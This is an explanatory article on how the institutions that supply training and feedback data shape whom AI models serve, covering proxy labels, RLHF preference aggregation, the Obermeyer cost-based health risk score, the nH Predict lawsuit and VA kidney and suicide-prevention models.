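# How the Institutions That Supply Training and Feedback Data Shape Whom AI Systems Serve

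## How a source of data decides whom a model fits

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The resulting model takes in a description of a case, such as a loan application or a question typed into a chatbot, and returns a prediction, a score or a piece of text. The examples usually come from an organization that collected them for its own purposes. An insurer keeps claims so it can pay them, a hospital keeps charts to treat its patients and bill for the treatment, and a labelling company pays people to compare chatbot answers because a developer ordered the comparisons.

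A model tends to work best for people who resemble those in its examples, and it predicts whatever the examples measure. An organization's ordinary decisions about whom to admit, insure or hire can therefore determine whom an AI system works well for, sometimes years before anyone plans to build one. This can happen without anyone intending it, and often no one records it.

### The terms

A hypothetical bank trains a model on its past loans to score new applicants, then licenses the model to credit unions around the country.

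The *source institution* is the organization whose activity produces the records or ratings a model learns from, here the bank. The *covered population* is the people whose records, words or judgements are in the data, here the bank's past borrowers. The *served population* is the people on whom or for whom the model is used, here everyone who applies for a loan at one of the credit unions. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, make the same distinction between a "development population" and a "use population", and warn that the two may not match.

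A *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower missed three payments in a row. A *proxy label* stands in for what one actually wants to know. A bank wants to know who is creditworthy, but its database doesn't record that, so it uses missed payments instead. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also gives the examples of re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending and a supervisor's review as a proxy for performance at work.

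*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and actual outcomes, checked at each level of the score. Of the borrowers the bank's model scores at 5% risk, about 5 in 100 should default, and of those it scores at 20%, about 20 in 100. The check normally compares the score with the label, so it can miss flaws in the label itself. If the bank quietly gives some customers but not others extra time to pay, the score can match the recorded defaults perfectly and still be wrong about who is creditworthy.

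The *hidden population* is the people whose situations or preferences a model fits without anyone having said so or deliberately chosen them. If most of the bank's past borrowers drew a monthly salary, the model may be accurate for salaried applicants and inaccurate for seasonal workers, even though nobody at the bank intended this.

*Provenance* is the record of who produced data, from whom, for what purpose and under what rules. For the bank, it might be a note that the loans came from branches in two cities and went only to applicants approved by a loan officer. The approval matters because the bank never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid.

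### Four points at which an institution fixes the population

An institution that supplies data decides whom it records, what it records as the outcome, whose judgement counts, and which tasks it sets or questions it asks. A flaw in any one of these decisions can make a model work badly for some group, even when the other three are sound.

The easiest effect to see is that a data source leaves some people out. Suresh and Guttag point out that data gathered through a smartphone app will include too few older and poorer people, because fewer of them own smartphones. Records of a disease may exist only for patients who seemed ill enough to need further screening. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Image classifiers trained on it were worse at recognizing a bridegroom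 in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs, performed poorly in Black patients, probably because its makers had trained its algorithm mainly on white patients.

In their work with health providers and insurers, however, Obermeyer and colleagues found a different fault far more often. The model was built to predict the wrong outcome, such as a patient's costs instead of how sick she was. They recommend writing down the ideal target before looking at any data, then comparing it with the variable the model actually predicts. Routine tests can't detect this fault because they compare predictions with the label, and a model can predict a bad label very well.

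Suresh and Guttag use two imagined engineers to show why the two faults need different remedies. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more examples of women, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

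The source of the data also determines whose judgement a model learns, because many labels are opinions, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a manager's performance review. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who judge chatbot answers. They may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as members of a representative sample of the public. Each role calls for different recruits. A company that wants its own views applied should hire people who will reproduce them, one that needs medical evidence should hire people with medical knowledge, and one that claims the public's authority needs a random or representative sample. Designers rarely state which role they have in mind, and their quality control can then determine whose judgement is used. If a company tests its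 recruits against answers it wrote itself and drops those who differ, the remaining labels will reflect the company's judgement, however varied the people it first hired.

Finally, the source determines which tasks and questions the data covers. A bank that never offered small loans to market traders has no evidence on how traders repay them. With chatbots, the questions people put to the model during training set the range of topics it learns about. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this point about prompts in general. The wording of a question also affects the answers. One person can honestly answer no to "Is this answer offensive?" and yes to "Would most people find this answer offensive?"

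### A coverage example

The following figures are invented. A hospital network trains a model to detect a heart condition, and 94% of the patients in its records are men. The model is right for 90% of the men and 70% of the women. Its overall accuracy is

0.94 × 90% + 0.06 × 70% = 84.6% + 4.2% = 88.8%.

A buyer who sees only the 88.8% has no reason to suspect that the model is less accurate for women. Even if its accuracy for women were 50%, no better than a coin toss, the overall figure would fall only to 87.6%. If a clinic whose patients are half women buys the model, and accuracy for each group stays the same, overall accuracy there will be 80%, and accuracy for women will still be 70%.

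The same weights also affect which improvements the developer pursues. One extra point of accuracy for men raises the overall figure by 0.94 points, but accuracy for women would have to rise by nearly 16 points to have the same effect. A team that works to raise the overall figure will therefore spend its effort on men without ever having discussed whether it should. Separate figures for each group would reveal the gap, but only if the source institution recorded sex and had enough women in its test data to measure the model's accuracy for them. Representative sampling would not solve the problem either, because if women really were 6% of patients everywhere, the sample would still give the model few examples of them. Suresh and Guttag make this point about a group that forms 5% of the true population.

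### How human feedback trains a chatbot

A language model starts out as a program that predicts how a text will continue, and its developers train it on very large collections of writing. They usually go on to train it on examples of good answers. The version they have at that stage is the *reference model*. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, takes over from there:

1. The developer, or a labelling company working for it, assembles prompts, meaning questions and instructions of the kind a user might type.
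2. The model produces two answers to each prompt.
3. A *rater* reads both answers and chooses the better one. All the raters who contribute to one set of data make up the *rater pool*, and their recorded choices are *preference data*.
4. The developer trains a second model on these choices. This *reward model* gives any answer a score, and training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.
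5. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the reference model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes raters' choices as judgements that people make under instructions, in a cultural setting and often under time pressure, and adds that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Developers also use AI models as raters, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI choices in the latest systems. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. For most systems, then, there is no public record of where the preference data came from.

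Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If rX and rY are the scores of answers X and Y, then

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rX − rY))),

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Only the gap between the scores matters. With a gap of zero the formula gives 50%, with a gap of 1 it gives 73%, and with a gap of 3 it gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

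The formula gives each answer a single score and doesn't account for who chose it, so it treats disagreement between raters as random error around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where people's opinions really differ, fitting such scores amounts to holding a vote under rules that nobody chose openly.

### Eighty raters against twenty

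In another invented example, 100 raters compare two answers to one prompt. Eighty always prefer X and twenty always prefer Y. The best-fitting scores make the Bradley-Terry probability that X is preferred equal to the observed share, 0.8. This requires exp(rX − rY) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Up to this point the twenty have lost nothing, because the reward model's scores reproduce the 80/20 split exactly.

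The loss comes in step 5. Training there seeks the highest value of

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model),

where the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β, the Greek letter beta, sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation of the best solution: the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β). For two answers this means

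odds of X against Y = odds under the reference model × exp((rX − rY)/β).

If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, its odds are 1. Since exp(1.39) is about 4, the new odds are 4 raised to the power 1/β. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a pool that splits 51 to 49.

| β | Odds of X when raters split 80 to 20 | How often the model gives X | How often it gives X when raters split 51 to 49 |
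|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 52% |
| 0.1 | about a million to 1 | 99.9999% | 60% |
| 0.01 | more than 10^60 to 1 | practically always | 98% |

The model answers in proportion to the raters only at β = 1, and developers use much lower values. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. The preferences of a fifth of the raters can thus disappear from the model's behaviour even though the reward model counted them all. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse".

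Recruitment matters most when raters are almost evenly split. At β = 0.01, replacing two of the hundred raters can turn a 51 to 49 split into 49 to 51, and X then drops from 98% of the model's answers to 2%. A labelling company could cause such a swing without noticing, simply by hiring in one city instead of another. When several raters judge the same pair, the minority's preferences may be lost before the reward model is trained, because developers commonly take a majority vote first, a practice that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as standard. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model but is designed to reach the same solution, so it protects minorities no better.

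### Noise, starting odds and strength of feeling

Erasing a minority's preferences is sometimes right. If half of all people believe a misconception, for example, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. A tilt towards the majority also helps to remove raters' mistakes. In one widely used set of preference data, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues report that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. But the tilt has the same effect whether twenty raters disagree with the majority because they were careless or because they have different needs.

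The example also simplifies by giving both answers equal starting odds. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from two real language models, the reference model often gave one answer nearly all the probability. Suppose it favoured Y by 99 to 1. At β = 1 the finished model would give X only about 4% of the time, even though 80 of 100 raters preferred it, while at β = 0.1 it would almost always give X. Developers therefore cannot protect minorities just by raising β, since a high value also preserves whatever slant the reference model took from its earlier training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that a high β keeps the model close to a version that follows human preferences less well. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that when the reward model is imperfect, a β below 1 may partly correct its scores, and would then distort the results less than the table suggests.

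Real prompts also have far more than two possible answers, which can soften the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by how often each beats the others on average. A compromise that hardly anyone dislikes can therefore rank above the favourite of a narrow majority. This helps a minority when a compromise exists, but it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

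The most serious omission from preference data is how much each choice matters to the person making it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on getting into college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Perhaps 80% of the customers have high incomes and would rather read something else. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly harms the students who need the money. If each of eighty customers gains 1 unit and each of twenty loses 10, the group is 120 units worse off, yet the reward gap still favours leaving the grant out by 1.39. High-income families are this chatbot's hidden population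 simply because they are most of its customers.

Better records of raters' choices could help. Some rating screens let people mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce these marks to a simple choice between answers before training. With only one choice from each rater, a developer cannot distinguish a pool in which nobody cares from one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to recover the different groups in a pool. The method depends on knowing which choices came from the same person, so a developer cannot use it if its labelling company delivers the choices without that link.

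## Insurance spending used as a measure of sickness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help to patients with complicated illnesses. Patients in these programmes may have a dedicated team of nurses and more appointments with their regular doctor, so that someone notices trouble before it becomes an emergency. Places are expensive, and health systems rely on computer-generated risk scores to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

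In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these scores. Outside researchers usually see only the results of commercial software, but this team also had the score's input data and knew what it was designed to predict. Their data come from 2013 to 2015, so the findings describe the product as it was then.

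### From insurance claims to a place in the programme

The hospital in the study calculated a score for every patient each year. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored higher than 55% of patients, her primary care doctor received background information and a request to consider enrolling her.

The score was based on insurance claims, the bills that hospitals, doctors and pharmacies send to an insurer. For each patient, the model used one year of diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs from these claims, along with age, sex and type of insurance. Its maker deliberately left out race. The model was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

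The programme was for people with complex health needs, so spending was a proxy label for need. Spending was convenient because a claims database records it to the dollar so the insurer can pay the bills, but records an illness only if someone has treated the patient and billed for it. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is available in many data sets and doesn't need cleaning first.

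### Sicker patients at the same score

The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and 29% through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The researchers linked each patient's score to medical records for the year the score was supposed to predict, and compared Black and white patients with the same score.

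At the 97th percentile of scores, where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, with higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the difference in diabetes alone would be associated with a 30% difference in death rates.

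A simulation estimated how this affected enrolment by swapping patients at the cut-off. It compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, she took the white patient's place. The simulation repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

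That second figure measures how unequal the cut-off was, not what a better model would achieve. The simulation used illnesses from the year the score was supposed to predict, which no model could have known in advance. It also replaced white patients above the cut-off only with Black patients from below it, never with sicker white patients. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, the Black share of its top group was well below 46.5%, though still far higher than under a model trained to predict cost.

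### A score that was right about money

The score nevertheless passed the standard calibration check, which compares predicted with actual spending. A hospital that used this check to look for racial bias would have found almost none. At the median score, later spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

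The score could predict spending accurately and still underestimate how sick Black patients were, because they generated less spending than equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions.

Suppose that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year for patients in one group and $1,500 for patients in another. A model that predicts spending perfectly would predict $6,000 for both a patient with three illnesses in the first group and a patient with four in the second. It would rank the two patients equally, so making spending predictions more accurate wouldn't help the sicker patient.

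Average spending also hides the problem, because the higher figure for Black patients might suggest that they were getting plenty of care. Black patients in the study cost 12% more than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they had 58% more active chronic conditions (an average of 1.9 against 1.2).

Leaving out race did not prevent this. The model learned to predict future spending from past spending, and both already reflected the difference in care.

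Obermeyer and colleagues offer two broad explanations for that difference. Poverty makes care harder to use even for people with insurance, who may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Race can also affect how patients and doctors interact. The researchers cite a randomized trial in Oakland, California, in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. In their own data, Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and kidney dialysis. One would expect that pattern if illnesses often went untreated until they became severe.

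The score therefore implicitly served patients whose spending reflects how sick they are. In this hospital, those patients were more often white, although the maker did not intend to favour them.

### Three labels for the same patients

To test how much the label mattered, the researchers then trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

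| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. Both predictions used the same patients and the same information about them, so the increase came from the change of label alone. As with the biased ratings of job candidates, more data of the same kind would not have helped.

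The three models looked much more alike on the measures a buyer would normally check. Each picked out a group with a large share of both costs and illness. A developer could have defended any of the three labels as a sensible measure of need, and might never have noticed how much the choice changed who got help.

A count of chronic conditions is also a flawed measure, because it gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one and can miss a condition that no doctor has diagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that no single measure captures health. The lack of one is partly why developers find cost attractive.

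### The case for predicting cost

Programmes of this kind exist partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most may offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that this made cost a reasonable thing to predict. Predicting cost was also standard practice. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used risk scores by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

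Total cost is a worse label than avoidable cost even for a programme meant only to save money, because such programmes can reduce only some costs. The evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that the programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and on help at home. A manager who cared only about money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs. In the table, the top group of the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for the top group of the avoidable-cost model. The share of Black patients was also about 1.5 times as large in the avoidable-cost model's top group.

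Both versions of the argument also assume that the patients at highest risk gain most from extra care, which may be false. Some people are so ill that a few more appointments change little, while a patient at lower risk might need only a phone call about her medicines to stay out of hospital. Insurance claims can't be used to test this assumption, because they don't show what would have happened to the same patient without the programme.

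### How little the doctors changed

Doctors could correct the score's errors when they decided whether to enrol patients who fell below the automatic cut-off. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers estimate that the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores. They conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, because the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant (P = 0.83).

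Much larger corrections were possible. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health, regardless of cost, would have raised it to 29.2%. However, the doctors couldn't choose entirely freely, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as whether a patient lived in a nursing home or had kept her insurance without a break.

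### What changed after 2019

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the model's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

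This was strong evidence that a developer could repair the score cheaply with data it already had, but it was still an experiment. The researchers were working with the maker, without pay, on better measures of health that they hoped to include in a future version. Their paper names neither the product nor the company. When Scientific American asked eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, all declined to comment.

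There is little evidence that the rest of the industry followed, and badly chosen labels were still common in 2021, when the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* appeared.

Some health systems have begun to question ranking patients by risk. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* describes a trial at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which built a score for how much a patient would benefit from help after leaving hospital. Between May and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 9,959 low-risk patients at 19 hospitals either to usual care or to a programme that included a review of their medicines and weekly phone calls for 30 days. A ranking by risk would have put these patients last. Because the assignment was random, a trial like this can measure the effect of the help, which neither cost nor a count of illnesses can measure.

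### People who make no claims

Changing the label cannot help people who are missing from the data. Everyone in the 2019 study and in the maker's own check had insurance. People without insurance generate no claims, so a model trained on claims learns nothing about them. Similarly, a model trained on veterans' health records learns little about women.

Insured people who rarely see a doctor are harder to notice, because they do appear in the data. Someone who can't take time off work for an appointment and someone in perfect health may both have no claims for the year, and the model can't distinguish them. Counting chronic conditions instead solves only part of this problem, since a person who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses either.

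### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

Records of past care also help manage how long individual patients stay in a facility. nH Predict is a tool for older people who leave hospital but still need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. naviHealth has used it since July 2019 for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company, bought naviHealth in 2020.

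According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long a patient will stay, how much therapy she will have and how much she will recover. It also shows where similar patients went afterwards. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others.

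If the tool was trained on the length of past stays, as this description suggests, it may have the same weakness as a score based on cost. How long people stay in a facility depends partly on when their insurers stop paying, so the tool's estimates of how much care patients need would partly reflect earlier coverage decisions.

The lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in November 2023. Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, had broken his leg and ankle the year before. According to Potter, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage, even though it had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide. Potter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a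 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

Press reports often repeat the complaint's claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the approximate share of patients who won after challenging a refusal. Only about 0.2% of patients challenged one, and they may well have had the strongest cases, so the figure is very weak evidence of how often the other refusals were wrong. Appeals also often succeed across the industry. In 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage plans won more than 80% of their appeals against refusals of advance approval for care, whatever software their insurers used.

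UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says the nurses and therapists who coordinate care can approve more days, but only its physicians can refuse them, and that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's case, but says they make the final choice using their clinical judgement. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a physician.

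The tool could therefore affect coverage even if the company's account is entirely accurate. An estimate that is too short could lead to an earlier review, and so to an earlier chance of refusal, without any physician ever looking at the estimate. Coordinators are free to choose another date, but they may not do so often. Doctors in the 2019 study were also free to depart from a score, and their decisions hardly changed the outcome.

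The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The finding supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time as its tool, nH Predict, came into use, so the finding doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the tool.

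No court has yet decided whether nH Predict took the place of doctors. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, and left two that rest on the insurance contracts. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members paid too much for their plans because they didn't get the human review they had been promised. In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth Group add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can block lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies the main allegations and points out that the court has not certified a class, so the plaintiffs can't yet sue on behalf of other members.

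In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification and set a December 2027 target for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may move later, because the court invited both sides to propose extensions in its *Minute Entry* (2026) from the September hearing.

A trial might still not reveal what data nH Predict was trained on. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. But the company can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool, because the judge was not persuaded that they mattered to a contract dispute.

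## Veterans' health records and the women they miss

Veterans' medical records leave out most women, just as insurance claims leave out people without insurance. People generally qualify for health care from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) through service in the armed forces, which have always recruited far more men than women. The VA treats patients in 172 hospitals and more than 1,000 clinics and keeps their records electronically, so it can offer AI developers years of data on millions of people.

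The number of women using VA services has grown, however, from 159,810 in 2001 to more than 800,000, according to the Fuller Project's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, a 2024 investigation by a nonprofit newsroom that covers women's issues. Women are now 30% of new patients. A model trained on past records therefore learns from a group with a higher share of men than the patients it will serve.

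Researchers have closely examined two models built on these records. One predicts kidney injury, and the VA has not put it into use. The VA has used the other since 2017 to help choose which veterans get extra care to prevent suicide.

### DeepMind's kidney model

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often affects people already in hospital for something else. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. By then the damage may be hard to reverse. In 2019 researchers from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented a model that could warn doctors up to 48 hours in advance. They had developed and tested it on the records of 703,782 veterans. With two false alerts for every true one, it predicted 55.8% of all episodes among hospital patients.

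The researchers disclosed the model's main weakness. Women were only 6.38% of the patients in their data, and "model performance was lower for this demographic", they wrote, as quoted in Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. The model predicted 56.0% of men's episodes but only 44.8% of women's, as Cao notes in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (2024). As in the invented example of the heart model, the overall figure almost matched the figure for men.

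One possible explanation was that the model had too few women to learn from, which data on more women would solve. The other was that the VA treats women differently, so that the same illness looks different in their records. That problem could persist however many women's records a developer added from other hospitals.

### A test in Michigan

DeepMind did not release its model, so a University of Michigan team led by Cao built an approximation, described in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022. DeepMind's main model was a neural network, but the VA computers available to the team lacked the graphics processors needed to train one efficiently, so the team rebuilt another type of model DeepMind had tested, made of *gradient-boosted decision trees*. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient that ends in a number. Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting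 errors left by the earlier ones.

The team trained the model on VA data and tested it on both VA and Michigan patients. The VA data covered 278,813 hospitalizations at 118 hospitals, and 94% of the patients were men. The University of Michigan data covered 165,359 hospitalizations, about half of them for women. Every six hours during a patient's first week in hospital, the model used 1,467 pieces of information, such as test results, medicines and earlier diagnoses, to predict how severe any kidney injury would be over the next 48 hours. Severity runs from stage 1, a modest rise in creatinine, to stage 3, usually a more than threefold rise, and patients who need dialysis form a further group.

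The team measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who is about to develop the injury than to one who is not. Guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%.

For injuries of all severities combined, the model performed nearly as well for women as for men among VA patients, with an AUC of 79.4% for women and 81.9% for men, although it tended to overestimate women's risk. The performance gap was much larger for injuries of stage 3 or worse, where a missed warning matters most.

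To test whether more data on women would help, the team continued training the model on a fifth of the Michigan hospitalizations, which added ten trees to the original 160. The table shows the AUC of both versions for injuries of stage 3 or worse.

| Model | Patients tested | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 160 trees | Michigan | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| Extended, 170 trees | Michigan | 85.5% | 88.6% |
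| Original, 160 trees | VA | 71.1% | 83.9% |
| Extended, 170 trees | VA | 69.1% | 82.8% |

In Michigan, the ten trees improved predictions for both sexes and halved the gap between them, from about 6 percentage points to 3. At the VA, they made predictions slightly worse for both sexes, and the gap grew from about 13 points to 14.

### Why more women did not close the gap

Adding Michigan's female patients to the training data helped women there but not women at the VA, which suggests that a shortage of women was not the only problem. Cao and her colleagues then checked whether the two groups of women differed. The VA women were a little older, more of them belonged to ethnic minorities, and far fewer had heart failure (6.5% against 23.2%).

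The team drew 3,119 women from the Michigan test data to match the VA women in average age and in the shares who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The extended model's AUC for this matched group was 85.6%, almost the same as for all Michigan women and far above the 69.1% for VA women, which suggests that these characteristics do not explain the gap. Cao says in the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* that the VA result surprised the team to some extent.

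The way the VA treats women is therefore the likelier cause, although the study doesn't identify a particular practice. One possibility is blood testing. An injury is recorded in these data only if someone measures the patient's creatinine, and the model also relies on earlier tests to predict the injury. If VA doctors tested women less often than men, or later in an illness, a model fitted mainly to men would misjudge the women's records. Records from women in Michigan could not correct this, because Michigan's doctors had ordered their tests. The data thus reflect an institution's habits of care as well as its patients, which also complicates moving a model from one hospital to another.

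The evidence for this explanation is limited, because only 94 women in all the VA data reached stage 3 or worse, compared with 2,150 men. The test data held a fifth of the patients, so perhaps 19 of those women. The extended model's 95% confidence interval for VA women is 63% to 75%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats repeated predictions for the same woman as independent. A one-point widening of the gap could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the gap did not close, because the interval for the matched Michigan women, 82% to 89%, is well above the one for VA women. Matching on four characteristics may still have missed ways in which women veterans differ, such as injuries from their service.

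The results also come from the reconstruction, although press reports such as Fierce Biotech's attribute them to Google's own system. The reconstruction had no access to billing codes, and its overall AUC at the VA was 82.0%, compared with 88.9% for DeepMind's version of the same type of model.

The team found no comparable gap between racial groups. Cao suggests this may be because a fifth of the VA patients were Black, a larger share than in Michigan. The same records can cover one minority well and another poorly, so a developer has to check each group separately.

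### How REACH VET chose its 61 variables

The VA's suicide prevention model is part of a programme named REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). Every month, the model scores all patients who have used VA care in the previous two years. The VA then flags the 0.1% with the highest scores at each medical facility, more than 6,000 people nationwide. A coordinator alerts a doctor or mental health worker, who reviews the veteran's care and offers more help where it seems useful. Because the list has a fixed length, any change that adds a veteran also removes one.

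*Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the model developed. The VA and the National Institute of Mental Health began work on it in 2013. Their first version used 381 variables, and the suicide rate among the 0.1% of patients it ranked at highest risk was 30 times the rate among patients overall. But its size made it hard to run every month, so the VA worked with scientists at Harvard to shrink it.

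In the presentation *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, McCarthy, a VA researcher who has worked on the programme since its early stages, outlines how researchers chose the model's variables. They first added variables one at a time and used data held back from the fitting to decide how many to keep. They then chose which ones to keep with an *elastic net*, a method that penalizes the weights in a model so that those of variables that add little fall to zero. The 61 that remained predicted suicide about as well as the original 381.

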